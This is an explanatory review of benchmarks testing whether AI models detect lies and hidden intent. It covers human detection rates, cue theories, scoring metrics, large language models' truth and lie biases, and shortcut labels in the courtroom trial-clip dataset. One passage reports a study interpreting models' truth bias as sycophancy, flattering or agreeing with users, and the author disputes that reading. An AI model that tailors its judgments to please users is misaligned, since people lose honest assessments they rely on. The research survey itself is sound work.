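# Benchmarks for lie detection and hidden-intent inference by AI models

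## What these benchmarks test, and how well people do at it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an answer key, which researchers use to compare AI models. In benchmarks for lie detection and hidden-intent inference, the model gets a recording or transcript of people talking and has to say whether a speaker is lying or what the speaker is trying to achieve. The material includes courtroom video, party games, television scenes and laboratory sessions in which volunteers lie on request. Many of the models are multimodal, meaning they take images, video or sound as well as text.

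A test item might show a woman talking to her webcam for about 40 seconds about someone she knows, and ask whether she is lying or telling the truth. In this example, the correct answer is "lie". The Miami University Deception Detection Database consists of clips like this from 80 speakers, who each recorded two true accounts and two invented ones. Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) showed some of the clips to 2,000 people for *Through the Looking-Glass*, and the viewers judged slightly more than half of them correctly.

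### Lies, misleading truths and hidden goals

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made so that someone will believe it. Someone selling a used car might say it has never been in an accident. If she is repeating what the previous owner wrongly told her, her statement is false but she isn't lying. If she knows about the crash, she is lying. She would also be lying if she wrongly believed there had been a crash and denied it, because the definition depends on what she believes.

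Someone selling a car can also mislead the buyer without saying anything false. If her brother crashed the car while driving it alone, she can truthfully say, "I've never had an accident in it." Deception is a broader term than lying and means causing, or trying to cause, a false belief through a lie, an omission or a misleading truth.

A hidden intent is a goal that a speaker has but does not state. For example, a used-car seller might describe the mileage accurately and offer a real discount for cash today because she wants the money before the buyer thinks of calling a mechanic. Many hidden intents are innocent, such as planning a surprise party for someone, so detecting one does not show that the speaker is lying.

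### From a speaker's mind to a score

Every benchmark in this field has the same structure. A speaker either believes what she is saying or doesn't, and she wants something. Her beliefs and aims may or may not affect her behaviour, and a camera, microphone or transcript captures part of that behaviour. Someone attaches a label, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct. The model then receives the recording, and its score depends on whether its answer matches the label.

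Researchers can observe a speaker's behaviour but not her beliefs, so they have to infer what she believes from something else, such as a court's verdict, an instruction they gave her, or the rules of a game. How well these labels match the speaker's actual beliefs varies a good deal between benchmarks. A model's answer also doesn't show how the model reached it. If all the liars in a dataset were recorded in one room and everyone else in another, a model could score perfectly by recognising the room.

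Models answer these benchmarks in three forms: a verdict of true or lie, a choice from a list of possible intentions, or, most demanding, an explanation in their own words that a person or another model has to grade. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines versions of all three in MIDA, a benchmark that uses video of Werewolf, a party game in which players hide secret roles. For each utterance, the model first picks persuasive strategies from a list of six, such as accusation, defence or a claim about one's own identity, which is close to identifying the speaker's intention. It then labels the statement TRUE, FALSE or NEUTRAL and adds a justification. The correct label depends on what the speaker privately knew at that moment, which should keep an honest mistake from counting as deception.

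### The human record

Models are usually compared with people, and the usual figure for how accurately people detect lies is 54%. It comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which pooled results from 206 published and unpublished documents covering 24,483 judges. Guessing would give 50%, since exactly half of the statements were lies in about nine-tenths of the samples. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 messages, each from a different stranger, and a typical message lasted 52 seconds. Much like a model given a benchmark clip, the judges had no training or polygraph and rarely had a chance to see how the speaker normally behaves.

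The judges recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to call statements true, which is known as truth bias. Overall accuracy varied little between studies. Fewer than one in seven samples averaged above 60%, and the best reached 73%. After Bond and DePaulo allowed for random variation in small samples, the standard deviation between studies was only 4.5 percentage points. Police officers, psychiatrists and job interviewers did no better than students, despite their experience.

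Bond and DePaulo argue that people do have some ability to detect lies, since a four-point edge over chance across so many judges isn't luck. Relative to how much judges differ from one another, the effect is larger than roughly 60% of those that social psychologists have meta-analysed. This is a fair point about psychology, but so small an edge is little help to an interviewer deciding about one suspect.

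Newer results look similar. In *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, from August 2026, participants were right in 52.3% of their 394 judgments and called 67% of the statements true.

### Why lying might show, and how little it does

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, give two possible explanations for this record. People may look for the wrong cues (anything observable in face, voice, body or words that might go with lying), or there may be few good cues to find.

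The best-known reason to expect cues to lying is the leakage hypothesis, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed in 1969. They argued that liars feel some emotion about lying, such as fear, guilt or delight at getting away with it, and cannot suppress it completely. They expected the legs and feet to reveal more than the face, because people have more practice at controlling their faces. But an honest person under suspicion may be just as frightened as a liar. Vrij, Hartwig and Granhag make this objection in *Reading Lies*, their 2019 review of the field, and also question the value of micro-expressions, the fleeting full-face expressions that Ekman thought would betray a concealed emotion. The only published experiment on micro-expressions they could find identified them in 14 video fragments, 2% of the total, and six of the 14 came from people telling the truth.

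The cognitive-load account instead explains cues to lying by the mental effort it takes. A liar has to invent details, avoid any that the listener could contradict, and try to seem credible, while an honest speaker mostly has to remember. The account therefore predicts that lies will be vaguer and less plausible than truths, and the evidence tends to support this. But Vrij and colleagues concede that the extra effort may not produce clear cues by itself, and that interviewers seem to need special questioning methods to bring them out. This matters for benchmarks that use finished recordings, because the model cannot question the speaker.

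The main evidence on cues to lying is a 2003 meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, which Vrij and colleagues summarise. The meta-analysis covered 116 studies and 158 cues. At least six studies had examined each of 50 cues, and 14 of those 50 differed reliably between liars and truth tellers. Thirty-five of the 50 were at least partly nonverbal, and 26 of these showed no relation to lying. The other nine had an average effect size of d = 0.25, where d is the gap between the liars' average and the truth tellers' average divided by the spread within the groups.

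A judge who relies on a single cue with a d of 0.25 can classify at best 55% of speakers correctly. This assumes that half of the speakers are liars and that the cue follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. The best rule is then to draw a line midway between the two averages and call everyone on one side a liar. The share of correct verdicts is Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The strongest of the 14 cues, how direct and involved the speaker sounds, has a d of 0.55 and gives 61%. So a judge who measured a typical valid nonverbal cue perfectly would do about as well as the untrained public.

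People also hold wrong beliefs about how liars behave. The most widespread stereotype is that liars look away, but the pooled data show no link between gaze aversion and lying. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, participants correctly identified only two of ten verbal cues that do separate lies from truths, while participants in the study it replicated had identified six. Better beliefs could help only to a limited extent, because the cues are so weak.

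Combining cues helps more. Vrij and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis of studies in which researchers coded several nonverbal behaviours objectively and combined them with statistical models. Accuracy rose to about 68%, which still means a wrong verdict for nearly one speaker in three. The 68% figure is probably the most relevant one for AI models, which could in principle code and combine cues in the same way.

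People seem to detect lies better when they can hear the speaker than when they can only see them. Vrij and colleagues report that judges in the 2006 meta-analysis scored 52% with pictures alone, 56% with pictures and sound, and 63% with sound alone. The order is safer to rely on than the exact values, which seem hard to reconcile with an overall average of 54%. The order still gives some reason to doubt that adding video to a transcript necessarily makes a lie easier to spot.

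### Levine's truth-default theory

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks the search for cues is a mistake from the start. Levine's *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* proposes that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and that listeners believe them unless something triggers suspicion. Without a trigger, listeners don't even consider that the speaker might be lying. Levine regards this as sensible, since most people are honest most of the time and conversation could hardly work otherwise, although it lets the occasional liar go undetected.

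Experiments on lie detection prompt people to consider whether someone is lying, and benchmarks prompt models in the same way. According to *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a commentary written from the truth-default position, people without such a prompt catch almost no lies in real time. If so, the 47% of lies that judges catch in experiments overstates how well people do in everyday life.

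*Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) recommends finding out the facts first, asking questions whose answers can be checked, and comparing what the person says with what is already known, rather than relying on cues. It distinguishes behaviours that can be counted, such as pauses or the number of details, from demeanor, the overall impression of confidence or unease. Demeanor misleads because some people's manner does not match their state of mind. An honest autistic person, for example, may come across as deceptive. Counting details can mislead too. Levine lacks visual memory and cannot give a visually detailed account of a real event, so anyone counting details would reach the wrong conclusion.

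If that is right, a short clip of a stranger talking about another stranger leaves out most of what makes lie detection possible. A score near 50% on such clips isn't enough to tell whether the model has no skill or the clips contain few clues to find.

The 2026 experiment with the webcam clips, by Navajas Fernández and colleagues, bears on this dispute. Each participant watched six clips, three true and three false. Some clips were unaltered, some had retouched skin and a virtual background, and some replaced the speaker with an animated avatar. The avatars did not make lies harder to spot, as they should have if faces and gestures give liars away. In the two parts of the study, accuracy was 52.3% and 54.1% for unaltered video, and 54.1% and 53.4% for avatars. Viewers called about 60% of the unaltered speakers truthful, and avatars did not significantly change that.

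Participants relied on different cues when they judged avatars. Only 17% named gaze as an influence on their judgment, compared with 42% for the original video, and more of them cited fluency and the consistency of the story. They trusted the avatars less, and where avatars and ordinary video appeared side by side, they were also less sure of their verdicts. These differences did not affect their accuracy.

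Navajas Fernández and colleagues take the result as evidence against cue theories. It is some evidence, but the study could reliably detect only changes of three to five percentage points, so it could have missed the effect if watching faces improved accuracy by only a point or two. About 14% of participants (289 people) earned a $2 bonus for judging at least five of the six clips correctly. Random guessing would have earned the bonus for 11%. If every participant had a 53% chance of being right on each clip, the figure would be 14%, so the payments give no reason to suspect that some participants were unusually good at detecting lies.

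### Who wants machines that can do this

Kang and colleagues want AI models to recognise deceptive intent in order to improve conversational assistants and content moderation. The older motive is security. Vrij and colleagues write that thousands of people have died in terrorist attacks that could have been prevented if someone had detected the deception behind them. Social scientists are also interested in using AI models in place of human participants. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, tried this in 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model now several generations old. Its best result was 57.7%, on statements about feelings towards friends.

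The harm from a bad lie detector falls mostly on honest people. Knowable Magazine's *The truth about lying* describes two men who people thought were lying about a crime, one because he didn't seem upset enough and the other because he seemed too upset. The second spent nearly 16 years in prison, and both were later exonerated.

A better detector would bring its own problems. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that beat human accuracy and offered its predictions to participants in an experiment. People were reluctant to accuse anyone of lying without the classifier, but the minority who asked for its prediction consistently relied on it to make accusations. Such tools are also hard to withdraw. In a statement on idw, a German science news service, the psychologists Kristina Suchotzki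 and Matthias Gamer point to the polygraph, which has been very difficult to get rid of despite growing evidence that it has low validity and is biased against innocent suspects.

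## How judgments about lies are scored

A judge who labels each statement a lie or the truth can err by missing a lie or by accusing an honest speaker. These mistakes are rarely equally harmful, and the percentage of correct judgments alone doesn't show how many of each the judge made.

Two rates describe a judge's performance: H, the share of lies that she catches, and F, the share of truths that she wrongly calls lies. H, F and the base rate, which is the share of statements that are lies, determine nearly every other score in use. The table shows the results for a judge with an H of 25% and an F of 15% on two sets of 2,000 statements.

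| | Half are lies | 5% are lies |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught | 250 of 1,000 | 25 of 100 |
| Truths called lies | 150 of 1,000 | 285 of 1,900 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 82% |
| Precision | 62.5% | 8% |
| F1 for lies | 36% | 12% |
| Macro-F1 | 51% | 51% |
| d′ | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy of always answering "true" | 50% | 95% |
| Macro-F1 of always answering "true" | 33% | 49% |

### Accuracy and the base rate

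Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Our judge gets 1,100 of the first 2,000 statements right (55%) and 1,640 of the second 2,000 (82%). Her accuracy rises even though her skill hasn't changed, because she does better on truths than on lies and the second set has more truths.

The 82% is also worse than it looks, because someone who answered "true" every time would score 95% on the second set. Any accuracy figure means little without this constant-answer score for comparison.

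In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in published work. They pooled results from 3,653 models that classify statements from their text alone. Where 90% of a dataset's items belonged to one class, the predicted average accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% a model would get by always choosing that class.

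### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of accusations that are right. When half the statements are lies, our judge makes 400 accusations and 250 are correct. When 5% are lies, she makes 310 and only 25 are correct, so more than nine in ten of the people she accuses are honest. To be right half the time at that rate while still catching a quarter of the lies, she could wrongly accuse only 1.3% of honest speakers, compared with 15% now.

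Recall is the same as H when lies are the target class. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. With lies as the target, F1 ignores the truths that the judge correctly believed, so the score depends on which class the researcher chooses as the target. In the balanced set, our judge has an F1 of 36% for lies and 65% for truths.

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, including any third class, such as the NEUTRAL label in MIDA. Researchers often prefer it for lopsided data because always giving the same answer scores zero on every other class. But the score for a constant answer still depends on the base rate. Always answering "true" earns a macro-F1 of 33% when half the statements are lies and 49% when 5% are. Our judge's 51% is therefore clearly better than always answering "true" in the first case, but only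 negligibly better in the second.

### Separating skill from bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separately measures how well a judge can tell lies from truths and how readily she calls a statement a lie. It assumes that every statement gives her some level of suspicion. Her suspicion levels for lies and truths form two overlapping bell curves, with lies slightly higher on average. She calls a statement a lie when her suspicion passes a threshold.

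The distance between the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and is the inverse of the function Φ in the earlier calculation about cues. For our judge, z(25%) is −0.67 and z(15%) is −1.04, which gives a d′ of 0.36. A judge with no skill says "lie" equally often for lies and truths, so her d′ is zero whatever her bias.

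The criterion c measures where she puts the threshold:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A criterion of zero means that the threshold lies midway between the curves. Our judge's criterion is 0.86, so she has a truth bias and must be quite suspicious before she accuses anyone. A negative criterion would mean a lie bias.

If she moved her threshold to the midpoint with no change in skill, she would catch 57% of lies and wrongly accuse 43% of honest speakers. Her accuracy would rise from 55% to 57% on the balanced set but fall from 82% to 57% on the set with 5% lies, where an even smaller share of her accusations would be right.

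Bond and DePaulo's averages, 47% of lies caught and 39% of truths doubted, correspond to a d′ of about 0.20 and a mild truth bias. The judgments in *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies* give about 0.12, with 35% of lies caught and 31% of truths doubted. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a large replication in which people who generally trust others showed more truth bias than less trusting people but no difference in accuracy.

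Most studies of AI models define truth bias more simply, as the share of all statements that the judge calls true, and treat anything above 50% as biased. This works when half the statements are lies, but when 95% are true, a perfect judge would have a "truth bias" of 95%.

### Ratings and the ROC curve

A model can also give a suspicion rating, say from 0 to 100, and let the user choose the threshold above which a statement counts as a lie. Lowering the threshold raises both H and F. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots H against F at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, usually written AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen truth. Random ratings give an AUC of 50%, and perfect ratings give 100%.

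With bell curves of equal width, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is Φ(d′/√2), or 60% for our judge. If she gives only verdicts, they provide just one point on the ROC curve, and joining it to the corners with straight lines gives an area of 55%. This equals her balanced accuracy, the average of her accuracy on lies and her accuracy on truths. An AUC from ratings and an AUC from verdicts are therefore different measurements, even for the same judge.

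These scores can differ considerably, even for quite recent models. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), which covers the related task of telling AI-generated video from real footage, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly labelled more than 99% of the real clips but fewer than 5% of the fakes. Its balanced accuracy was about 51% and its macro-F1 about 36%. When the prompt asked for a rating, its AUC was about 60%, so it had some ability to rank fakes above real clips, which its verdicts barely reflected.

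### Choosing between two statements

Some tests, called forced-choice tests, present one true statement and one false one and ask which is which. A judge cannot answer "true" to everything, because she has to reject exactly one of the pair. The task is also easier than judging a single statement, since she can compare the two and doesn't need a threshold for calling something a lie.

Under the same assumptions, the expected score in a forced choice is Φ(d′/√2), the same formula as for the area under the curve. Our judge would get 60% of pairs right, compared with 55% of single statements. The gap widens with skill, so an unbiased judge who gets 75% of single statements right would get 83% of pairs right. A model that scores 60% on pairs therefore hasn't beaten a person who scores 57% on single statements.

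*How large language models separate truth from lies by modeling the user* gave ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of autobiographical claims from a user they were familiar with. Each model picked the true claim in 24 of 25 pairs (96%), which corresponds to about 89% accuracy for an unbiased judge of single statements. Even the lower figure is very high, but most benchmarks test judgments about strangers.

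### How much a small test can tell

A confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a score. The usual 95% interval for a score p on n items is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

If our judge gets 55% on 200 statements, the interval runs from 48% to 62%, so she might be guessing. She would need to score 55% on about 380 statements to rule out guessing. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55% needs nearly 800 statements.

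The formula breaks down for small tests and extreme scores. For 24 correct out of 25, it gives an interval from 88% to 104%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the same result, it runs from 80% to 99%.

Both formulas assume that the items are independent, which is often untrue. Twenty-five pairs from one user are weak evidence of how the model would do with another user. The value of d′ is also unstable when a judge accuses almost no honest speakers, because one more or one fewer accusation changes it a lot. If the judge accuses none, d′ is infinite unless the researcher adds a small correction.

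### Truth bias in the first language models

In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and from three models from 2022 and 2023, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. People were right 50–53% of the time and called 59–64% of the statements true, while the models called 67–99% true, depending on the prompt. GPT-4 did not raise the possibility of deception unless asked about it, much as Levine's theory predicts for people.

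The prompt strongly affected the models' judgments. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reprints figures showing that the models in that study caught only 1% of lies when the question was neutral. When the prompt stated that half the statements were deceptive, they caught 45%, but they also wrongly doubted 22% of the truths, up from almost none. Most of the change was in the criterion, meaning how readily the models called a statement a lie.

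Barkett and colleagues then tested whether reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, are less truth-biased. They gave eight newer models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, with three different prompts. On average, reasoning models called 59% of the reviews true, against 71% for ordinary models. The best result was 74.5% accuracy from OpenAI's o3, with 49.5% of the reviews called true. The Wilson interval for that accuracy is 68% to 80%.

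The average covers three pairs of models, and the pair from the Chinese company DeepSeek is a large exception. Its reasoning model was more truth-biased than its other model under all three prompts. The prompt's wording could also reverse a model's bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 66.5% of the reviews true when asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, but 29% when the prompt first mentioned that the text might be deceptive.

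Accuracy is a poor guide to how well these models could tell the reviews apart. Under the neutral prompt, o3 scored 67%, Claude 3.5 Haiku 62.5% and GPT-4.1 54.5%, but their hit and false-alarm rates give d′ values of about 0.90, 0.97 and 1.04, respectively. The order of these d′ values isn't meaningful, because GPT-4.1's rests on a single false accusation in 100 honest reviews. Still, o3's lead in accuracy seems to come from a more suitable threshold for calling a review deceptive. With the prompt that mentioned deception, o3 was better than Haiku at telling the reviews apart, with a d′ of 1.32 against 0.47.

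Barkett and colleagues interpret high scores on truths and low scores on lies as sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter their users. This is hard to accept for hotel reviews, because the user in these experiments didn't write the review or express an opinion about it. A strict threshold for calling a statement a lie explains the same scores without assuming that the model tries to please the user.

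### When models assume guilt

Markowitz and Levine's 12 experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, show that truth bias is not a fixed property of AI models. The experiments used more than 19,000 simulated judges and varied the kind and length of the recording, whether the judge got video or only sound, the base rate, and the persona assigned to the model. Having the model play an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference to its accuracy or bias.

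Gemini's judgments varied with the material. When speakers described their feelings about friends, where it did best, it called 71.7% of them truthful. When the recordings showed people being interrogated about cheating, it called more than three-quarters of them liars. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a Michigan State University article, reports that in one experiment the model was right about 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.21, which is close to the human average, but the model was biased toward judging speakers to be lying, while people are biased toward believing them.

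A lie bias, or a tendency to judge statements as lies, reduces accuracy most when most people are honest. Markowitz and Levine found that Gemini scored below chance on a set of interviews where human judges had scored over 70%. Its accuracy fell to 15.9% when they used a realistic base rate of lies.

### A 2026 follow-up

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) extended this work to four other models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models judged 700 written statements and transcripts from five datasets, each time with a summary of one of seven theories of deception. In half of the runs, the model also received six passages retrieved from the theory's literature. Of the 39,200 judgments, 54.6% were correct. The retrieved passages did not affect accuracy.

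The models' bias toward answering "true" or "false" depended heavily on which theory the prompt described. With the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details that someone could check, the models called 32% of the statements true. With Levine's truth-default theory, they called 88% true. Average accuracy varied much less, from 51% to 59% across the seven theories. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for deciding but no more information about the statement.

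Their detailed results support this even more strongly than the averages do. The table shows results for four of the theories, from the runs without retrieved passages, on the hotel reviews and on interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. The d′ values were calculated from the published rates for lies and truths, pooled across the four models.

| Theory in the prompt | Hotel reviews: called true | Accuracy | d′ | Cheating denials: called true | Accuracy | d′ |
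|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | 50% | 71% | 1.08 | 52% | 51% | 0.01 |
| Ekman's leakage approach | 83% | 63% | 1.23 | 25% | 33% | 0.04 |
| Interpersonal deception theory | 92% | 57% | 1.32 | 26% | 32% | −0.16 |
| Truth-default theory | 98% | 52% | 1.00 | 84% | 74% | 0.05 |

On the hotel reviews, accuracy varied by nearly 20 points while d′ stayed around 1. On the cheating denials, accuracy varied by more than 40 points, and the models had essentially no ability to tell liars from honest students under any of the prompts. Because 84% of the students in those interviews were telling the truth, always answering "true" would have been more accurate than the highest score, 74% for truth-default theory.

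Across the whole experiment, 59.4% of the 700 statements were true, because the two sets of cheating interviews contained few lies. Calling every statement true would therefore have been right 59.4% of the time, and none of the seven theories reached that accuracy on average. One of the two sets had only five lies, so each of its results on lies is based on 20 verdicts from four models judging the same five lies. The paper's intervals are too narrow because they treat these 20 verdicts as independent.

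A d′ of 1 on the hotel reviews is high, but it may not measure lie detection. Loconte and colleagues point out that the genuine reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor, while paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote the fake ones. A model could tell the two groups apart by differences between the writers that have nothing to do with lying. The reviews may also have been in its training data, because they have been public since 2011. With the same four prompts, d′ was between 0.08 and 0.16 on statements from the Miami database, where each speaker both lied and told the truth.

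### Trained classifiers

The models in these experiments were all zero-shot, meaning they had no labelled examples to learn from. Classifiers trained on such examples do better. Loconte and colleagues estimate their average accuracy at 74.4% (interval 71.2% to 77.4%) when half of the statements are lies, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3. They think accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75%, because methods in which people code statements by hand reach about the same level.

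The evidence for a ceiling is weaker for current language models than for older methods. Loconte and colleagues searched the literature in March 2025, and only 12 of the reports in their main analysis used large language models, mostly by prompting. Those models did about one point worse than simple statistical methods, while fine-tuned smaller language models did 3.5 points better. None of the studies described here tested the strongest models of December 2026.

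The 74.4% figure probably also overstates the accuracy of the trained classifiers. About a quarter of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used the hotel reviews, and researchers had tested fewer than a quarter of the classifiers on data from an independent source. Testing on independent data lowered the predicted accuracy by 4.7 points on average. In some earlier studies, a classifier trained to recognise insincere opinions did no better than chance at recognising false statements about what someone intended to do.

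## Courtroom clips labelled by trial outcome

Volunteers who lie for an experiment have little to lose, so researchers have also looked for recordings of people whose lies had serious consequences. In 2015, Verónica Pérez-Rosas and colleagues released the Real-life Trial dataset, which contains 121 short videos of defendants, witnesses and suspects, 61 labelled deceptive and 60 truthful. It became the standard test for lie detection on video. Camara, Maul and colleagues knew of no other public video dataset of high-stakes lies when they wrote *Can lies be faked?* (2022).

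The clips come from public recordings of trials, including famous trials such as Jodi Arias's, from police interrogations, and from the website of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Each clip shows one speaker, whose face is visible most of the time. Camara and colleagues count 56 speakers. They dropped 11 clips for problems such as a hidden face or several people in the foreground. The remaining 110 clips last 27 seconds on average.

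### From a verdict to a label

The labels are based on what courts and police concluded about the events. *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data* (Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues), a later paper co-written by the dataset's makers, describes the labelling rules. The last column of the table lists ways each label could be wrong.

| Speaker | Evidence | Label | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
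| Defendant or suspect denying a crime | Guilty verdict | Deceptive | The verdict is mistaken, or what she says in the clip is true |
| The same person on other facts | Police confirmed the facts | Truthful | She uses true facts to mislead |
| Defendant | Not-guilty verdict | Truthful | She did it, but the prosecution couldn't prove it |
| Exonerated person | Exoneration | Truthful | He is innocent but lies about a detail |
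| Witness | Police confirmed the account | Truthful | She lies about something the police didn't check |
| Witness supporting a defendant | Guilty verdict for the defendant | Deceptive | She sincerely believes what she says |

Suppose a defendant testifies that she was asleep when the murder happened, and the jury convicts her. Labelling her clip deceptive means inferring from the verdict that she committed the murder, that her statement was therefore false, and that she was lying because she knew what she had done.

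The verdict may be wrong. Şen and colleagues cite 873 exonerations in the United States between 1989 and 2012. The exonerated people in the dataset had all been found guilty, so if the researchers had labelled footage of their original trials by verdict, they would have labelled honest denials as lies. *Verbal and Nonverbal Clues for Real-life Deception Detection* (Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, 2015) describes a companion collection by the same team, in which an exonerated man recalls that the judge gave him a longer sentence for failing to show remorse. Acquittals are even weaker evidence, because they only mean that the prosecution did not prove its case.

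Even when the verdict is right, guilty people say many true things. In one clip labelled "deceptive", a man denies any part in a woman's disappearance, then corrects himself about when he phoned someone to tell her he was married. A guilty verdict contradicts only the denial. Şen and colleagues concede that a trial's outcome doesn't show whether someone lied at a particular stage of it. They therefore gave each speaker a single label based on the outcome, which made 24 speakers deceptive and 35 truthful (they count 59 speakers, not 56). These labels match the verdicts better, but they reflect guilt more closely than lying.

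Labelling clips by trial outcome can also mark honest mistakes as deception. A mother might give her son an alibi because she has confused two evenings. If the jury convicts him, her testimony is labelled deceptive, although she believed it.

The rules also tie the label to the speaker's role. Deceptive clips often show defendants, while many of the truthful ones show witnesses. Şen and colleagues found that "not" was the word most typical of deceptive speakers, and that "no" and "n't" also ranked high. They took this as a sign that liars concentrate on denying accusations. But innocent defendants also have accusations to deny, unlike a witness describing a burglary. A classifier could therefore score well on these clips by telling defendants from witnesses, without detecting lies.

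### How scores reached 96%

Pérez-Rosas and colleagues' own classifier labelled 75.2% of the clips correctly in 2015, using transcripts and hand-coded facial expressions and gestures. Later studies reported much higher scores. Camara and colleagues list video-only scores from these studies ranging from 57% to 100%, but describe the method behind the 100% score as vague.

*A Deep Learning Approach for Multimodal Deception Detection* (Krishnamurthy, Majumder and colleagues, 2018) reports a score of 96.14%, the best-documented of the very high scores. The system turned each clip's video, sound and transcript into three lists of 300 numbers and multiplied the lists entry by entry. It then added 39 hand-coded expressions and gestures, and used a small neural network to classify the clip as deceptive or truthful.

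Researchers use cross-validation to get a score from so few clips. They divide the clips into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. If they divide the clips at random, the same person can appear in both the training and test sets. A network could then recognise a face and repeat the label it learned for that face. The face would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is unrelated to lying.

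Recognising speakers could raise a model's score on these clips a lot. One person appears in 21 of the 110 clips that Camara and colleagues kept. The average and spread they report for clips per speaker imply that a typical clip belongs to someone with about eight clips in the set. Şen and colleagues think two studies, which reported scores of 84% and 97%, left other clips of the test speaker in the training data.

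Krishnamurthy and colleagues write that they avoided this by dividing the clips by speaker, so that nobody appeared in both the training and test sets (a speaker-disjoint split). If so, familiar faces cannot explain the 96%.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried several versions of the system and don't mention setting aside separate clips to choose among them. Choosing the version that does best on the test clips would inflate the score, especially with only 121 clips. Their results for single inputs are also odd. Video alone gave 93% and transcripts alone 90%, while hand-coded expressions and gestures gave 76%. They warn that a model trained on so few clips may overfit, learning quirks that don't hold elsewhere.

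Other speaker-disjoint results are lower. Şen and colleagues trained on 58 speakers, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 59. Their main result was 83% accuracy (49 of 59 speakers, 95% interval 72–91%), compared with 59% for labelling everyone truthful. This was the highest score among 24 combinations of inputs and classifiers, and it relied on people to code the facial expressions. When software did all the measuring, the best result was 73% (interval 60–83%). Software-measured facial movements alone gave 54–62%, roughly the same as labelling everyone truthful.

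Şen and colleagues' claim that their system beat people is doubtful. Three people judged the clips and averaged 72% per speaker with full video. Each person's score is a multiple of one-thirteenth, such as 69.23% or 76.92%. No number of correct answers out of 59 gives those percentages, so the scores may cover only some of the 59 speakers. In an earlier test by the dataset's makers, cited by Camara and colleagues, three people averaged 56% on single clips with sound and 46.5% on silent video.

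### Women, men and the label

A speaker-disjoint split doesn't remove shortcuts that different speakers share. In *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection* (2022), Mambreyan and Punskaya examined one such shortcut, the speaker's sex. The table shows how sex relates to the labels. The clip counts are calculated from percentages that Camara and colleagues give for their 110 clips, and the speaker counts are from Şen and colleagues.

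| | Deceptive clips | Truthful clips | Deceptive speakers | Truthful speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44 | 24 | 11 | 12 |
| Men | 9 | 33 | 13 | 23 |

Guessing that every woman is lying and every man is telling the truth would get 77 of the 110 clips right, or 70%.

Mambreyan and Punskaya trained a classifier to predict only whether the speaker was a man or a woman, then counted "woman" as "lie" and "man" as "truth". It reached 64.6% accuracy using measurements of movement in the video. A classifier that they trained on the truth and lie labels, with the same measurements, reached 57.4%.

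The normal classifier had a higher area under the ROC curve (AUC), however, at 69.3% compared with 59.3% for the one based on sex. It was therefore better at ranking deceptive clips above truthful ones, so it had probably picked up something besides sex. That could be a real cue to deception or another shortcut, such as the speaker's role in the trial.

Mambreyan and Punskaya conclude that bias in the datasets can explain the results of recent lie detection methods. Sex alone can't explain the highest scores, because even perfect knowledge of it gives a score of only 70%. More tellingly, leading methods did no better than chance on a dataset without such a bias.

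The link with sex also nearly disappears when each speaker is counted once. The same rule would then be right for 34 of 59 speakers (58%), slightly worse than calling everyone truthful. Women make up 39% of the speakers but 62% of the clips, so a few women with many clips probably cause most of the imbalance. This shortcut can't have raised Şen and colleagues' speaker-level scores by much, which is a point in favour of those scores.

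### Language models on the trial clips

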